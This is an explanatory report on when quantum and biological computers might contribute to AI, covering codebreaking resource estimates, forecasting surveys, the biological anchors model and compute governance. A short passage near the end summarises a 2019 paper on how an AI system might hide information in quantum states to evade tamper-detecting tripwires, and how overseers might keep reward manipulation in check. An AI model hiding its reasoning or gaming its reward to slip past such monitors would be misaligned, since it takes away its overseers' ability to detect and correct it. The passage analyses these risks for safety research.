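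A circuit's surroundings can also change what it calculates. *Environment-adaptive molecular neural networks enabled by heterogeneous threshold DNA neuron* (Xiong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a DNA network that classifies images of 64 squares. Its connections switch on as the solution becomes more acidic. At pH 7 it distinguished digits from letters, and at pH 5 it identified the individual characters 0, 9, A and Z. The team trained the weights on an ordinary computer, where the two modes reached 89% and 95% accuracy, and tested 20 images with real DNA. They suggest that a similar circuit could respond to the acidity around tumours, although tumours are only slightly more acidic than healthy tissue and much less acidic than pH 5.

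Body fluids and cells also contain enzymes that break down DNA, which would erase a circuit's weights. To prevent this, Huang and Noh propose chemically protected strands and sealed compartments. They also suggest using conventional AI to find patterns in data from many patients, and a DNA circuit trained on samples from one patient to make the decision at the bedside.

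## Forecasts of when the machines will arrive

Hardly anyone publishes forecasts of when quantum computers will train AI models. Most forecasts estimate when one will break RSA-2048 encryption, because governments and companies need to know how quickly to replace it. These forecasts draw on company plans, surveys, past trends and bets, and their dates range from 2030 to the 2050s. A machine that can break codes may still be of little use for AI. Biological computing has no agreed event to forecast.

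### Company roadmaps

IBM's roadmap schedules its first fault-tolerant quantum computer, Starling, for 2029. It would have 200 logical qubits and be reliable enough to run 100 million gates. Blue Jay, planned for 2033 or later, would have 2,000 logical qubits and run a billion gates. Quantinuum is also aiming for a fault-tolerant machine by 2029, and QuEra said in 2026 that business use was two or three years away.

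IBM has a good record of meeting its deadlines. In December 2023 it delivered Condor, a chip with 1,121 qubits, in the year it had promised, and it was aiming for an error-corrected commercial machine in 2029, according to the Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Kvantni napredek v IBM-u*. In 2025 it announced a decoder that works in under 480 nanoseconds, a year ahead of schedule by its own account, according to Tom's Hardware's *IBM unveils new 120 qubit processor and software stack*. IBM says it has met every milestone since it began publishing roadmaps in 2020. Other companies have done worse. Rigetti, a smaller American maker of superconducting chips, announced in 2018 that it would build a 128-qubit system within a year, but its largest processor at the end of 2024 had 84 qubits.

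IBM's results for 2026 are mixed. The roadmap called for circuits of 7,500 gates on up to three linked 120-qubit modules, and for a processor called Kookaburra that combines a quantum memory with a unit for logical operations. In September IBM introduced a version of its Nighthawk processor that runs more than 7,500 operations on one 120-qubit module, according to IBM (2026). It has also linked modules, but it moved states between them with a fidelity of 99.3%, short of the 99.9% target. Xataka's *IBM prepara Kookaburra, el procesador cuántico* predicted that IBM would very probably present Kookaburra at its conference in mid-November, but IBM did not mention the chip in its announcement on the opening day. IBM now plans a 1,040-qubit system for 2027, a year earlier than the roadmap's 2028 date for a machine of about that size.

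Companies choose their own milestones, so meeting them may not bring a useful machine much closer. IBM's Condor processor set a record for the number of qubits, but the processor IBM now calls its most powerful has only 120, because the quality of qubits matters more than their number.

The next steps are also much larger than the past ones. IBM's error-detecting experiments have so far run a few hundred "hard" operations, such as T gates, on up to 70 logical qubits. The US Department of Energy's target for late 2028 is 100 logical qubits and 100,000 hard operations, about 230 times as many operations as in IBM's experiments, according to The Vanguard USA's *IBM, ORNL and AMD launch quantum error-correction platform* (2026). If all of Starling's 100 million gates were hard operations, the number would have to rise another thousandfold about a year later.

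Since mid-2024 DARPA, the US military's research agency, has independently evaluated more than 20 companies to find out whether any approach to quantum computing can reach "utility scale" by 2033, meaning that a machine's calculations are worth more than it costs. In March, DARPA (2026) said this "now seems likely". In October it moved Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ into the final stage alongside Microsoft and PsiQuantum, according to The Vanguard USA's *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking*. DARPA has no machine to sell and had spent a year reviewing the plans of companies at the previous stage, so its opinion is better evidence than a company's roadmap. But the final stage, in which a government team tests the hardware, has only begun.

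### How the target moves

When quantum computers will be able to break codes depends on how large a machine is needed and how fast hardware improves. In a resource estimate, researchers calculate how many qubits and how much time an algorithm needs on hardware with stated properties. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) reduced the number of qubits to under a million, with a running time of less than a week. Both estimates assume the same hardware: a grid of qubits that interact only with their neighbours, gates that fail once in 1,000 uses, and a round of error checks every microsecond.

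Some of the saving came from storing idle logical qubits more densely and from cultivating magic states instead of distilling them in large factories. The rest came from a method of arithmetic that Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher introduced in 2024. It replaces each large number with its remainders after division by several small primes. To multiply 6 by 8, for example, one can divide both by 3, 5 and 7. The remainders are 0, 1 and 6 for the first number and 2, 3 and 1 for the second. Multiplying the matching remainders gives 0, 3 and 6, and the only number from 0 to 104 with those remainders is 48. A quantum computer can process the small numbers one at a time in the same few qubits, and it needs only the leading digits of the final result. Gidney's example for RSA-2048 uses 25,000 primes of 22 bits each. The method needs more gates than the 2019 version,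 which is one reason the calculation takes days instead of hours.

Estimates fell again in 2026.

| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Neighbouring qubits only, 0.1% gate errors |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | A month | 0.1% errors, codes that need longer connections |
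| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Qubits with almost no bit flips |

Gidney achieved the saving without assuming better hardware, but the 2026 estimates depend on hardware that nobody has yet built at scale. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) uses quantum LDPC codes, which pack many logical qubits into one block but require connections between distant qubits. IBM designed its Loon chip to test such connections. With a million qubits, the same architecture would take eight hours at superconducting speeds, but nearly three months with trapped ions that complete one round of checks per millisecond, even if their gates were ten times as accurate.

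Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the French company Alice & Bob, assume in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* that the computer is built from cat qubits, a type of superconducting circuit. Adding photons to the circuit makes bit flips exponentially rarer and phase flips only somewhat more common, so the error-correcting code mainly has to correct phase flips. The paper's main qubit estimate requires a qubit to go about 100 years between bit flips, far longer than anyone has measured. If the interval were only an hour, an extra layer of error correction would raise the total to about 45,000 qubits.

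Estimates of how many qubits a neutral-atom machine would need for codebreaking vary widely. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026), from the company Oratomic, gives the lowest estimate for codebreaking in general, while *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) gives fifty times as many for RSA-2048. Researchers have already trapped more than 6,000 atoms in one array, but trapping atoms is much easier than computing with them.

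Quantum computers may break elliptic-curve cryptography before they break RSA-2048. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), from Google, estimates that breaking the elliptic-curve signatures that protect Bitcoin would take 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, about a tenth of the gates needed to break RSA-2048. It estimates that the attack would need fewer than half a million physical qubits.

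The best machines of 2026 have about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, according to *Quantum Horizon* (2026). Reaching 20 million would take about 14 doublings, a million about ten, and 100,000 between six and seven. If the number of qubits doubled every year and their quality kept up, Gidney's paper alone would have brought the date more than four years closer by lowering the requirement from 20 million to a million.

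AI may speed up this work. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) describes using language models to find circuits that need fewer resources. Published estimates may also stop reflecting the best methods. In *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"*, Aaronson warns that researchers will at some point stop publishing their estimates to avoid helping adversaries, and may already have stopped.

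### Expert surveys

The longest-running survey comes from the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research organisation, and the security company evolutionQ. Every year since 2019, they have asked specialists how likely it is that someone will build a quantum computer able to break RSA-2048 in 24 hours. In the latest edition, Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, 26 experts gave an average probability of 28% to 49% within ten years and 51% to 70% within fifteen. Each expert chose a range of probabilities, such as 30% to 70%, so the lower figure is the average of the bottoms of those ranges and the higher figure is the average of the tops.

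The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* gives the higher ten-year figure as 27% in 2022 and 31% in 2023. The figure reached 34% in the 2024 report and then jumped to 49%. It would rise somewhat even if nobody changed their mind, because each survey's ten-year period ends a year later than the previous one's.

Experts surveyed in 2019 were more optimistic about codebreaking by about 2035 than those surveyed in 2025. Sevilla and Riedel (2020) point out in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* that half of the 2019 group thought it likely or highly likely by 2035. In the 2025 survey, only 6 of the 26 experts gave a probability above 70%, the survey's boundary for "likely", for a ten-year period ending at about the same time. Expectations fell in 2022 and 2023 and have only partly recovered. Different people answered each time, so this does not show that individual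 experts changed their minds.

In *Record Predictions, But Can the Survey Keep Up?*, Ivezic (2026) criticises the survey's small and shrinking sample, which fell from 37 respondents in 2023 to 32 in 2024 and then to 26. None of the 26 is based in China, and few work for companies that build the machines. With so few respondents, three experts moving from the 30–70% range to the next range up would raise the lower average by 4.6 points, about half of its rise from the 19% the Global Risk Institute gave in 2024 to 28%. The survey also closed before the Pinnacle, Oratomic and Google estimates appeared. Ivezic, a security consultant, would rather track engineering measurements, but this still requires judging how fast they will improve. None of the survey's ten-year forecasts has come due yet, so its accuracy is unknown.

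### Extrapolating the trend

Sevilla and Riedel tried to replace opinion with data. They collected the number of qubits and the two-qubit error rate of machines built since 2003, then combined the two into a measure called generalized logical qubits. It estimates how many nearly perfect logical qubits a machine could support with the surface code, and it can be a fraction:

generalized logical qubits = N / (2d − 1)²

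d = 1 + 2 × log(√10 × p / 10⁻¹⁸) / log(0.01 / p)

N is the number of physical qubits, p is their error rate, and d is the code distance needed to reduce logical errors to one in 10¹⁸. If one gate in 1,000 fails, d is 32 and each logical qubit requires 63², or 3,969, physical qubits. Sevilla and Riedel equated fault tolerance with a score of 1 and breaking RSA-2048 with a score of 4,100. At an error rate of one in 1,000, a score of 4,100 requires about 16 million physical qubits, close to the 2019 resource estimate.

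They then fitted exponential trends to the record values for superconducting machines and repeated the fit on 1,000 random resamplings of the data. The median forecast for fault tolerance was early 2030, with a 90% range of 2026 to 2033. The median forecast for breaking RSA-2048 was early 2050, with a range of 2039 to 2058.

Hardware has since fallen behind the trend on this measure. IBM's 156-qubit Boston processor, on which about 2 gates in 1,000 fail, scores 0.019. The best machine of 2019 scored 0.006, so the score has about tripled in seven years. It would have to grow another fiftyfold by early 2030 to reach the median forecast. Quantinuum's Helios, which has fewer but better qubits, scores 0.03. The 1,080 qubits IBM plans for 2028 would score 0.27 even if only one gate in 1,000 failed.

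In other ways, progress has been faster than the measure suggests. In 2024, Google's Willow chip stored a qubit more reliably when it used a larger code, although its score was far below 1. Such demonstrations don't need an error rate of one in 10¹⁸, and newer codes need far fewer physical qubits than the surface code. The requirement for breaking RSA-2048 has also fallen. Between the two median dates, the forecast score grows by about 52% a year. At that rate, reducing the requirement from 16 million physical qubits to 1 million would bring the RSA-2048 date forward by almost seven years, to about 2043, and reducing it to 100,000 would bring it to about 2038. This rough adjustment does not allow for the slow hardware growth since 2019.

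Sevilla and Riedel did not claim much precision. The typical resampled trend contained only 11 record qubit counts and 6 record error rates, and starting the data in 2014 instead of 2007 gave much earlier dates. They considered their assumptions optimistic because they ignored the difficulty of improving qubit number and quality together and assumed exponential growth would continue, but they did not foresee how far the requirement would fall.

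Newer models give earlier dates. Project Eleven (2026), a company that works on protecting cryptocurrencies from quantum computers, forecasts that these machines will be capable of codebreaking in 2033, with an optimistic scenario of 2030 and a pessimistic one of 2042. Such companies benefit from early dates because customers will pay more for protection they need soon.

### Bets and changed minds

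Prediction markets let people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price indicates the event's probability. In January 2026, prices on the Kalshi market implied a roughly 40% chance of a useful quantum computer by 2030. The odds of codebreaking by then could be much lower, since a machine could be useful to chemists but too small to break RSA-2048.

In 2012 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson offered $100,000 to anyone who could convince him that large-scale quantum computing is impossible. The offer reflected his confidence in the physics but included no date for a working machine. After a conference in December 2025, he wrote that the year's results had led him to take company roadmaps for 2028 and 2029 more seriously, though he still did not know how many years a large machine would take.

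The best-known sceptic is the mathematician Gil Kalai, who argues that noise will prevent quantum computers from scaling. The standard theory assumes that errors are mostly independent, but Kalai expects entangled qubits to fail together in ways that error correction cannot handle. He also argues that small noisy devices are too weak computationally to reach the low error rates that larger machines need. The results from Willow and Helios are evidence against his view, because logical errors fell as the codes grew. Aaronson writes that he has little doubt that Kalai is wrong.

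Gidney is more cautious in a comment on Aaronson's article, where he points out that ordinary errors are still frequent enough to hide rarer, more troublesome ones. He will consider the sceptics refuted when a logical Clifford gate fails only about once in 10¹² uses, and he thinks there is a more than 90% chance that at least one group will achieve this before 2030. At 27 microseconds per gate, one logical qubit would take almost a year to perform 10¹² gates, so a convincing test would need many qubits running in parallel.

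Pappalardo and colleagues propose breaking a 512-bit version of Diffie–Hellman, an older method for agreeing on secret keys, as another early test. Ordinary computers can also break it, but the quantum attack would use every component of the RSA-2048 attack. It would take 208 logical qubits and about 4.8 million Toffoli gates per run, so a machine slightly larger than Starling could attempt it.

In January 2025 Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said that 15 years would be early for very useful quantum computers and that 20 was more believable. Shares in quantum companies fell sharply. In March he said he had been wrong, and in June he said the technology was reaching an inflection point. No technical result in those months was large enough to justify the change in his position. NVIDIA also sells chips and software to quantum computing companies, so neither forecast deserves much weight.

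### Why the dates do not carry over to AI

Codebreaking has become easier mainly because researchers have found ways to use fewer qubits, often by running the calculation for longer. A spy agency can wait a week for one key, but an AI company needs enormous numbers of operations per second, which are harder to reach at slower speeds. Remainder arithmetic is also designed for the particular calculation in Shor's algorithm.

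Better error-correcting codes would also help AI algorithms, but they could remove at most a factor of 100 from the 10¹³ disadvantage that Gundlach and colleagues estimated, leaving a factor of 10¹¹.

IBM's roadmap shows the same gap. Blue Jay, the machine IBM plans for 2033, would have 2,000 qubits and run a billion gates. That is roughly what breaking RSA-2048 requires, although IBM may be counting easier gates than Toffolis. Loading the weights of the large LLaMA model once takes more than 10¹² T gates, over a thousand times Blue Jay's limit. IBM plans a tenfold increase in gates between 2029 and 2033. At that pace, a machine that could load the weights would arrive around 2045. It would also need to do useful computation with those weights faster than the conventional chips available by then.

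Forecasts of when quantum computers will break encryption are a better guide to when they could supply AI with chemical data. Calculating the energy of FeMoco takes about as many logical qubits and Toffoli gates as breaking RSA-2048, so both should become possible at around the same time.

Gartner (2026), a technology research firm, is one of the few organisations to have published a forecast about quantum computing for AI specifically. It predicts that no company will run a large AI workload on quantum hardware by 2028, and that fault-tolerant machines will have too few logical qubits for economically viable AI through 2030. This is a safe prediction given the hardware and algorithms of 2026, and Gartner does not say when the situation might change. Its competitor Forrester, in *Practical Quantum Computing By 2030 Is Likely*, expects both practical quantum computers and codebreaking by 2030.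 The codebreaking date is earlier than most experts expect, but the two firms' forecasts are compatible because a quantum computer could be practical for other work and still be useless for AI. Aaronson expects the eventual benefits for machine learning to be modest and thinks they probably won't matter in practice for a while.

### Biological computing has no comparable forecasts

Forecasters of quantum computing disagree about dates but mostly agree on what to measure. They can compare error rates with a known threshold, and they know roughly how many logical qubits and gates breaking RSA-2048 requires. Nobody has a comparable theory for living neurons. Researchers know of no threshold in culture quality above which adding cells reliably improves the result, and they have no estimate of how many cultured neurons a given AI task would take. The human brain shows that 86 billion neurons can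 be enough for language, but not how to grow or train them in a laboratory.

Past devices don't show a trend either. The CL1 has fewer cells and far fewer electrodes than DishBrain had in 2022, although it is easier to use and keeps its cells alive for months.

Forecasts are vague. Thomas Hartung of Johns Hopkins University, for example, said in 2023 that it would take decades to achieve something comparable to any type of computer.

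The size of a DNA network can be measured by the number of kinds of molecule it uses. Cherry and Qian's largest network used 305 kinds in 2018 and just over a thousand in 2025. If that rate of growth continued, a network with the 256 million kinds needed for one large matrix in Llama 3 would arrive in about 70 years, though two data points are far too few for a serious forecast.

For neurons, measurable milestones would be more useful than dates. The weaknesses of the experiments so far suggest five.

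| Milestone | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Settings chosen in advance improve learning in new cultures, with every result counted | A shortlist of 64 settings worked in new cultures, but the best 12 still need a separate test |
| A culture keeps a learned skill for a week without retraining | DishBrain's cultures seemed to relearn Pong in every session |
| Tissue used as a reservoir beats an artificial reservoir given the same data | Brainoware trailed conventional systems |
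| A culture needs fewer examples than the most efficient program given the same signals | Cultures beat DQN, a weak baseline for the task |
| A complete device uses less energy than a chip on the same task | A rough calculation for the food-finding task favours the chip by a factor of hundreds |

Laboratories could test the first four with equipment they already have, so results could come within a year or two. The fifth would probably require a new design in which one life-support system serves far more cells. A culture that could not retain what it learned would be a poor candidate for AI work however little energy it used, so the memory test should come before anyone tries to build larger devices.

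## What these technologies change in forecasts of AI

Many forecasts of advanced AI treat compute as the main limit on progress. A quantum or biological computer would bring the predicted dates forward if it made compute cheaper or reached the same result with fewer operations. How far forward depends on what else is improving.

### The biological anchors model

The best-known forecast of this kind is the biological anchors model, which Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published in 2020. It estimates when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's.

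Cotra first estimated how much compute the training would take with the methods of 2020. She based her guesses on the computing power of the human brain, the computation a brain performs in a lifetime, the information in the human genome, and all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed during evolution. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to match a human brain. At that rate, thirty years come to about 10²⁴ FLOP. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much, so a lifetime's worth is evidently too little with current methods. Cotra weighted the guesses and combined them into one probability distribution.

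The other half of the model estimates how much compute a developer can use in a given year:

Effective compute = dollars spent on the largest run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain since 2020

Cotra expected a training run in 2025 to cost $1 billion. At 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, that would buy 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP before any algorithmic gain, the factor by which better methods have reduced the compute needed for the same result. The price of compute would then halve every two and a half years. In Cotra's model, the probability that the compute needed for transformative AI would be affordable by 2050 was 46%. Cotra's own median date for transformative AI was also 2050.

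### Hardware beyond silicon in the forecasts

Cotra's model has no separate term for quantum computing, but Cotra gave it as one of several reasons to expect hardware prices to keep falling after progress in silicon chips levels off. Cotra considered optical computing, which calculates with light, a nearer prospect than quantum computing or reversible computing, which saves energy by not erasing bits. According to Cotra, the hardware price forecasts are the numbers in Cotra's report most likely to be wrong.

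Later models also include the effect of AI on research. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy extended the method in 2023, and Epoch AI's GATE model takes a similar approach. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), both divide software and hardware research into many tasks and estimate how AI will automate them. Such a model could represent a new kind of computer as a faster fall in the price of compute, but this would be inaccurate for a machine that helps with only a few kinds of calculation.

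A second set of price forecasts comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), for which the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, and 89 experts on threats to humanity. Hadshar compared their answers with Cotra's in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The superforecasters' median answers imply that the price of compute will halve every 4.1 years between 2024 and 2050.

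Over 25 years, compute becomes about 1,000 times cheaper if its price halves every 2.5 years, and about 70 times cheaper if it halves every 4.1 years. Hadshar attributes most of the long-run difference to disagreement about whether new technologies such as optical computing will cut prices substantially. Some tournament teams listed quantum computing among these technologies, and one participant expected it to make computing much cheaper very soon.

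The tournament's price forecasts deserve little weight. Only about 30 superforecasters answered the question, and one team noted that five of its eight forecasters had relied on faulty data. Epoch AI estimates that by 2023 a dollar already bought more compute than either Cotra or the superforecasters had predicted for the mid-2020s.

With the superforecasters' numbers, Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090 instead of 2050. Their lower spending forecasts contributed more to this delay than their price forecasts did.

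### How the dates have fared

Both dates now look too late. The tournament's participants underestimated AI progress in general. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI later achieved on four benchmarks, and experts gave 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

In 2022, Cotra moved the median date to 2040. The main error, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, was underestimating the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, based mostly on one study of image recognition, but in frontier AI it has improved by about 200% a year, or threefold. The image task was easy, and researchers had already made most of the obvious improvements on it, while the most advanced systems had more room to improve.

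Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, all of it on silicon, compared with the 3.6-fold that Astral Codex Ten says Cotra and Davidson expected. When John Crox put Epoch AI's newer figures into Davidson's model, the model's date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to about 2030.

These growth rates also show how much a cheaper kind of computer would be worth. If it cuts the price of compute by a factor k, and effective compute grows by a factor g each year, then

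Years gained = log k / log g

At the recent growth rate of 10.7 times a year, a tenfold cut in the price of computing brings the date forward by about one year. At 3.6 times a year, it brings the date forward by 1.8 years. If spending stopped growing and algorithms stopped improving, and only chip prices continued to improve at 49% a year, the same cut would bring it forward by almost six years. New hardware therefore matters most to forecasters who expect the other sources of progress to run out.

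### Quantum computers as a sudden supply of compute

In *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research*, Sevilla and Moreno (2019) argued that researchers who try to make AI systems pursue the right goals mostly don't need to understand quantum computing. They treated a quantum computer as a black box that performs known calculations faster. Its arrival would create a "compute overhang", a stock of extra computing power that developers could use immediately, but it would not produce new ideas about how to design AI. They also argued that a design that is safe only while the AI lacks computing power is not really safe.

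They found four possible exceptions, all related to monitoring an AI system while it runs:

- **Tripwires.** An alarm that detects tampering by inspecting the system's internal state may fail, because measuring a quantum state disturbs it. A system that hid information in a superposition would also have a plausible excuse, since the speedup requires superpositions.
- **Blinding.** Overseers with a quantum computer could base a system's reward on a calculation that a system without one cannot reproduce, which would make the reward harder to manipulate.
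- **Checking.** Such overseers might also verify the behaviour of a more capable system that has no quantum computer.
- **Side effects.** Contact with the outside world disturbs a quantum state, so it might seem easy to detect whether a quantum AI had acted on its surroundings. But the check would itself disturb the state.

Research since 2019 has made an overhang less likely. Unlike a black-box accelerator, which would speed up any calculation, a quantum computer helps only with suitably structured problems whose data it can load and whose answers it can read out efficiently. A quadratic speedup is too small to make a quantum computer competitive with a large group of AI chips, and the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture further limits where exponential speedups can be found. Sevilla and Moreno had themselves warned that the exponential speedups claimed for machine learning came with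 caveats that might make them useless in practice.

An overhang could still arise if companies build large quantum computers for chemistry and codebreaking, and someone then discovers a good quantum algorithm for training neural networks. Developers could run it on the existing machines without waiting years for new hardware. But there would be few such machines at first, and their owners would have other uses for them.

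The limits on speedups strengthen the conclusion that alignment researchers can mostly ignore quantum computing. The problem with tripwires arises only if an important part of the AI's reasoning takes place in a quantum state. More likely, a conventional model would use a quantum computer to calculate, for example, the energy of a molecule. Developers could inspect the model's weights and everything it exchanges with the quantum computer, because all of these would be ordinary numbers.

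### Three conditions for a contribution

For a new kind of computer to contribute to AI by a given year, someone has to build the machine, someone has to find a useful algorithm for it, and the combination has to beat the silicon of that year. The probability is therefore

P(contribution) = P(machine) × P(algorithm, given the machine) × P(beats silicon, given both)

The table applies this to two uses of quantum computers by 2040. The numbers are illustrative, not forecasts. The 60% chance of building the machine is within the 51% to 70% range that experts gave in 2025 for a codebreaking machine within fifteen years, but it is generous for training, which would require a much larger machine.

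| | Training language models | Supplying chemical data |
|---|---|---|
| Machine exists | 60% | 60% |
| Useful algorithm exists | 5% | 90% |
| Beats silicon | 10% | 30% |
| **All three** | **0.3%** | **16%** |
| If the machine were certain | 0.5% | 27% |
| If the algorithm were certain | 6% | 18% |
| If beating silicon were certain | 3% | 54% |

For training, the algorithm makes the most difference and is the most uncertain factor. Estimates of the chance of a suitable machine might reasonably range from 30% to 90%, which changes the result threefold. The chance of a suitable algorithm could defensibly be put at 0.1% or 20%, a 200-fold difference in the result. Most published forecasts, however, are about the machine.

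Good quantum algorithms for producing chemical data already exist, so the effect of quantum computers on AI forecasts in this area depends mainly on whether ordinary computers can produce equally good data. The effect of neuron-based computers is harder to forecast because nobody can yet specify the machine needed.

The three probabilities affect one another, so estimating them separately and multiplying them would be a mistake. Better algorithms need smaller machines, as happened with codebreaking, and engineers can build smaller machines sooner. Working machines let researchers test methods that they cannot analyse on paper. A machine that arrives ten years late has to compete with silicon that may be 54 times cheaper for the same performance.

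AI progress could affect all three factors at once. Suppose there are two equally likely futures, one in which AI greatly speeds up research and one in which it does not:

| | Fast research | Slow research | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine exists | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Useful algorithm exists | 9% | 1% | 5% |
| Beats silicon | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| All three | 0.41% | 0.05% | 0.23% |

The averages of the first three rows are the same as in the training example, but the overall probability is 0.23% instead of 0.3%. If faster research did not also improve silicon, and the chance of beating silicon stayed at 10% in both futures, the overall probability would rise to 0.42%. So AI progress can help or hurt a rival technology, depending on how much it also helps silicon.

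### AI as a researcher

AI is already speeding up work on quantum computers. In 2026, Claude helped researchers cut the number of gates in one molecular simulation about sixfold, neural networks decoded the errors in Quantinuum's Helios experiment, and NVision used AI to find a molecule for its quantum chips. In biological computing, a reinforcement-learning program helped train mouse organoids.

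These savings are useful but small compared with the 10¹³ disadvantage that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for quantum computers in deep learning. A sixfold reduction in gates brings quantum chemistry calculations closer to being practical, but training a language model on a quantum computer remains infeasible.

AI could have a larger effect on the search for algorithms. It has already found the first proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture and helped to prove that quantum computers can save memory. The same ability could produce a practical quantum algorithm for training AI models or show that a family of such algorithms cannot work. Either result would change the forecast more than another thousand qubits would.

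Meanwhile, AI and its developers keep improving the conventional computers and algorithms that these technologies would compete with. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year for ten years, and chips continued to improve at 49% a year per dollar, a dollar would buy about 3 million times as much effective compute in 2036 as in 2026. Neither trend is certain to last that long. Some of the algorithmic gains, such as better training data, might also help a quantum computer, but many would not, because the known quantum methods require unusually sparse or shallow networks. Classical methods are improving in chemistry too, as the 2026 calculation of FeMoco's energy showed.

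Developers who want more compute soon have good reason to assign AI researchers to software and silicon first. A better training method can be in use within days, and a better chip can be made in existing factories and installed in existing data centres. A quantum or biological computer would need new hardware and new algorithms before it was worth the effort.

### If advanced AI arrives on silicon first

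Astral Codex Ten puts the current range of forecasts for human-level AI at the late 2020s to the 2040s. Forecasts for codebreaking quantum computers run from 2030 to the 2050s, and training a language model would take a far more powerful quantum computer than codebreaking would. If these forecasts are right, advanced AI will probably be developed on silicon chips before quantum computers can help to train it. So even a forecaster who is sure that quantum computers will eventually be useful for AI has little reason to expect advanced AI sooner.

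The new hardware could still matter once AI systems do most research. They might develop quantum computers much faster than today's roadmaps assume, and might use them for chemistry and physics. For general computing, they would probably need a replacement for silicon less at first. Ho and colleagues estimate that silicon's energy efficiency can still improve about 250-fold over the Rubin chip. Other hardware would become more attractive as silicon approached that limit.

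If advanced AI needs far more compute than silicon can supply, as Cotra's evolution-based estimate implies, it would arrive late, and technologies such as quantum and biological computing would have decades to mature. Including them in a forecast therefore adds little to the chance of advanced AI by 2035, but it lowers the chance that progress stalls permanently when silicon stops improving.

### Effects on rules about compute

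Some laws and proposals regulate AI through the chips it runs on. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why this can work: large groups of AI chips are easy to detect, their owners can deny others access, regulators can measure their computing power, and only a few companies can make them. The European Union's AI Act, for example, treats the use of more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model as a sign that the model may pose systemic risk.

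The same paper says that even much better hardware might not change the role of such rules, partly because quantum computers are a long way off and poorly suited to training AI. Later work has added little about quantum computers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) leaves them out and describes their implications for governance as "less explored".

Quantum computers would be easy to regulate in some ways, because few organisations can build them. They would be harder to detect by their electricity use, since a current superconducting system draws only about as much power as ten Rubin chips. The main difficulty is measuring their computing power, because a limit set in FLOP does not naturally apply to a machine that performs no floating-point operations.

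This gap is not yet a useful loophole. The quantum computer that Hoefler and colleagues optimistically imagined would perform 10,500 multiplications a second, so 10²⁴ multiplications would take about 3 trillion years. A developer could get around the limit only with a quantum algorithm that trained a comparable model in far fewer steps. Regulators could respond by counting the FLOP that ordinary chips would need for the same result, although that number might be hard to establish.

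*Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) argues that neuromorphic chips, which are electronic chips modelled on the brain, pose a more immediate problem. Many of these chips compute with spikes instead of a steady stream of arithmetic, and some keep changing their weights while in use. The paper argues that FLOP limits would miss capable systems of this kind, and that an inspection of the weights would soon be out of date. But its main performance example, IBM's NorthPole, ran an ordinary 3-billion-parameter language model. Running a model on a different chip does not change how many FLOP its training took, so a training limit would still apply. The inspection problem is greater for living neurons, because nobody can read their connections at all, but no culture of neurons is yet capable enough for this to matter.

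A strict international agreement would have to consider other hardware from the start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Inspectors would recognise AI chips by features such as large, fast memory and circuits for multiplying matrices, which quantum and neuron-based computers lack. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient AI chips and leaves room to restrict other approaches to AI, including brain-inspired ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that small projects of that kind would be hard to detect because they might involve only a few researchers and common equipment.

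Controls on chips might encourage rival countries to look for alternatives. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that further restrictions would give them more reason to build their own computing industry. For now, a country in that position would gain much more from making or smuggling conventional chips than from building quantum computers.

Quantum computers are likely to cause problems for rules on AI computing power by breaking codes much earlier than by training AI models. One proposal in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* is to build chips that run a large job only if several parties, such as a regulator and an auditor, have approved it with digital signatures. If those signatures relied on RSA or elliptic curves, someone with a codebreaking quantum computer could forge them and use the chips without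 permission. Designers can avoid this by choosing signatures that quantum computers are not expected to break, but if the signature method is fixed in the hardware, they would have to choose it before the chips leave the factory.
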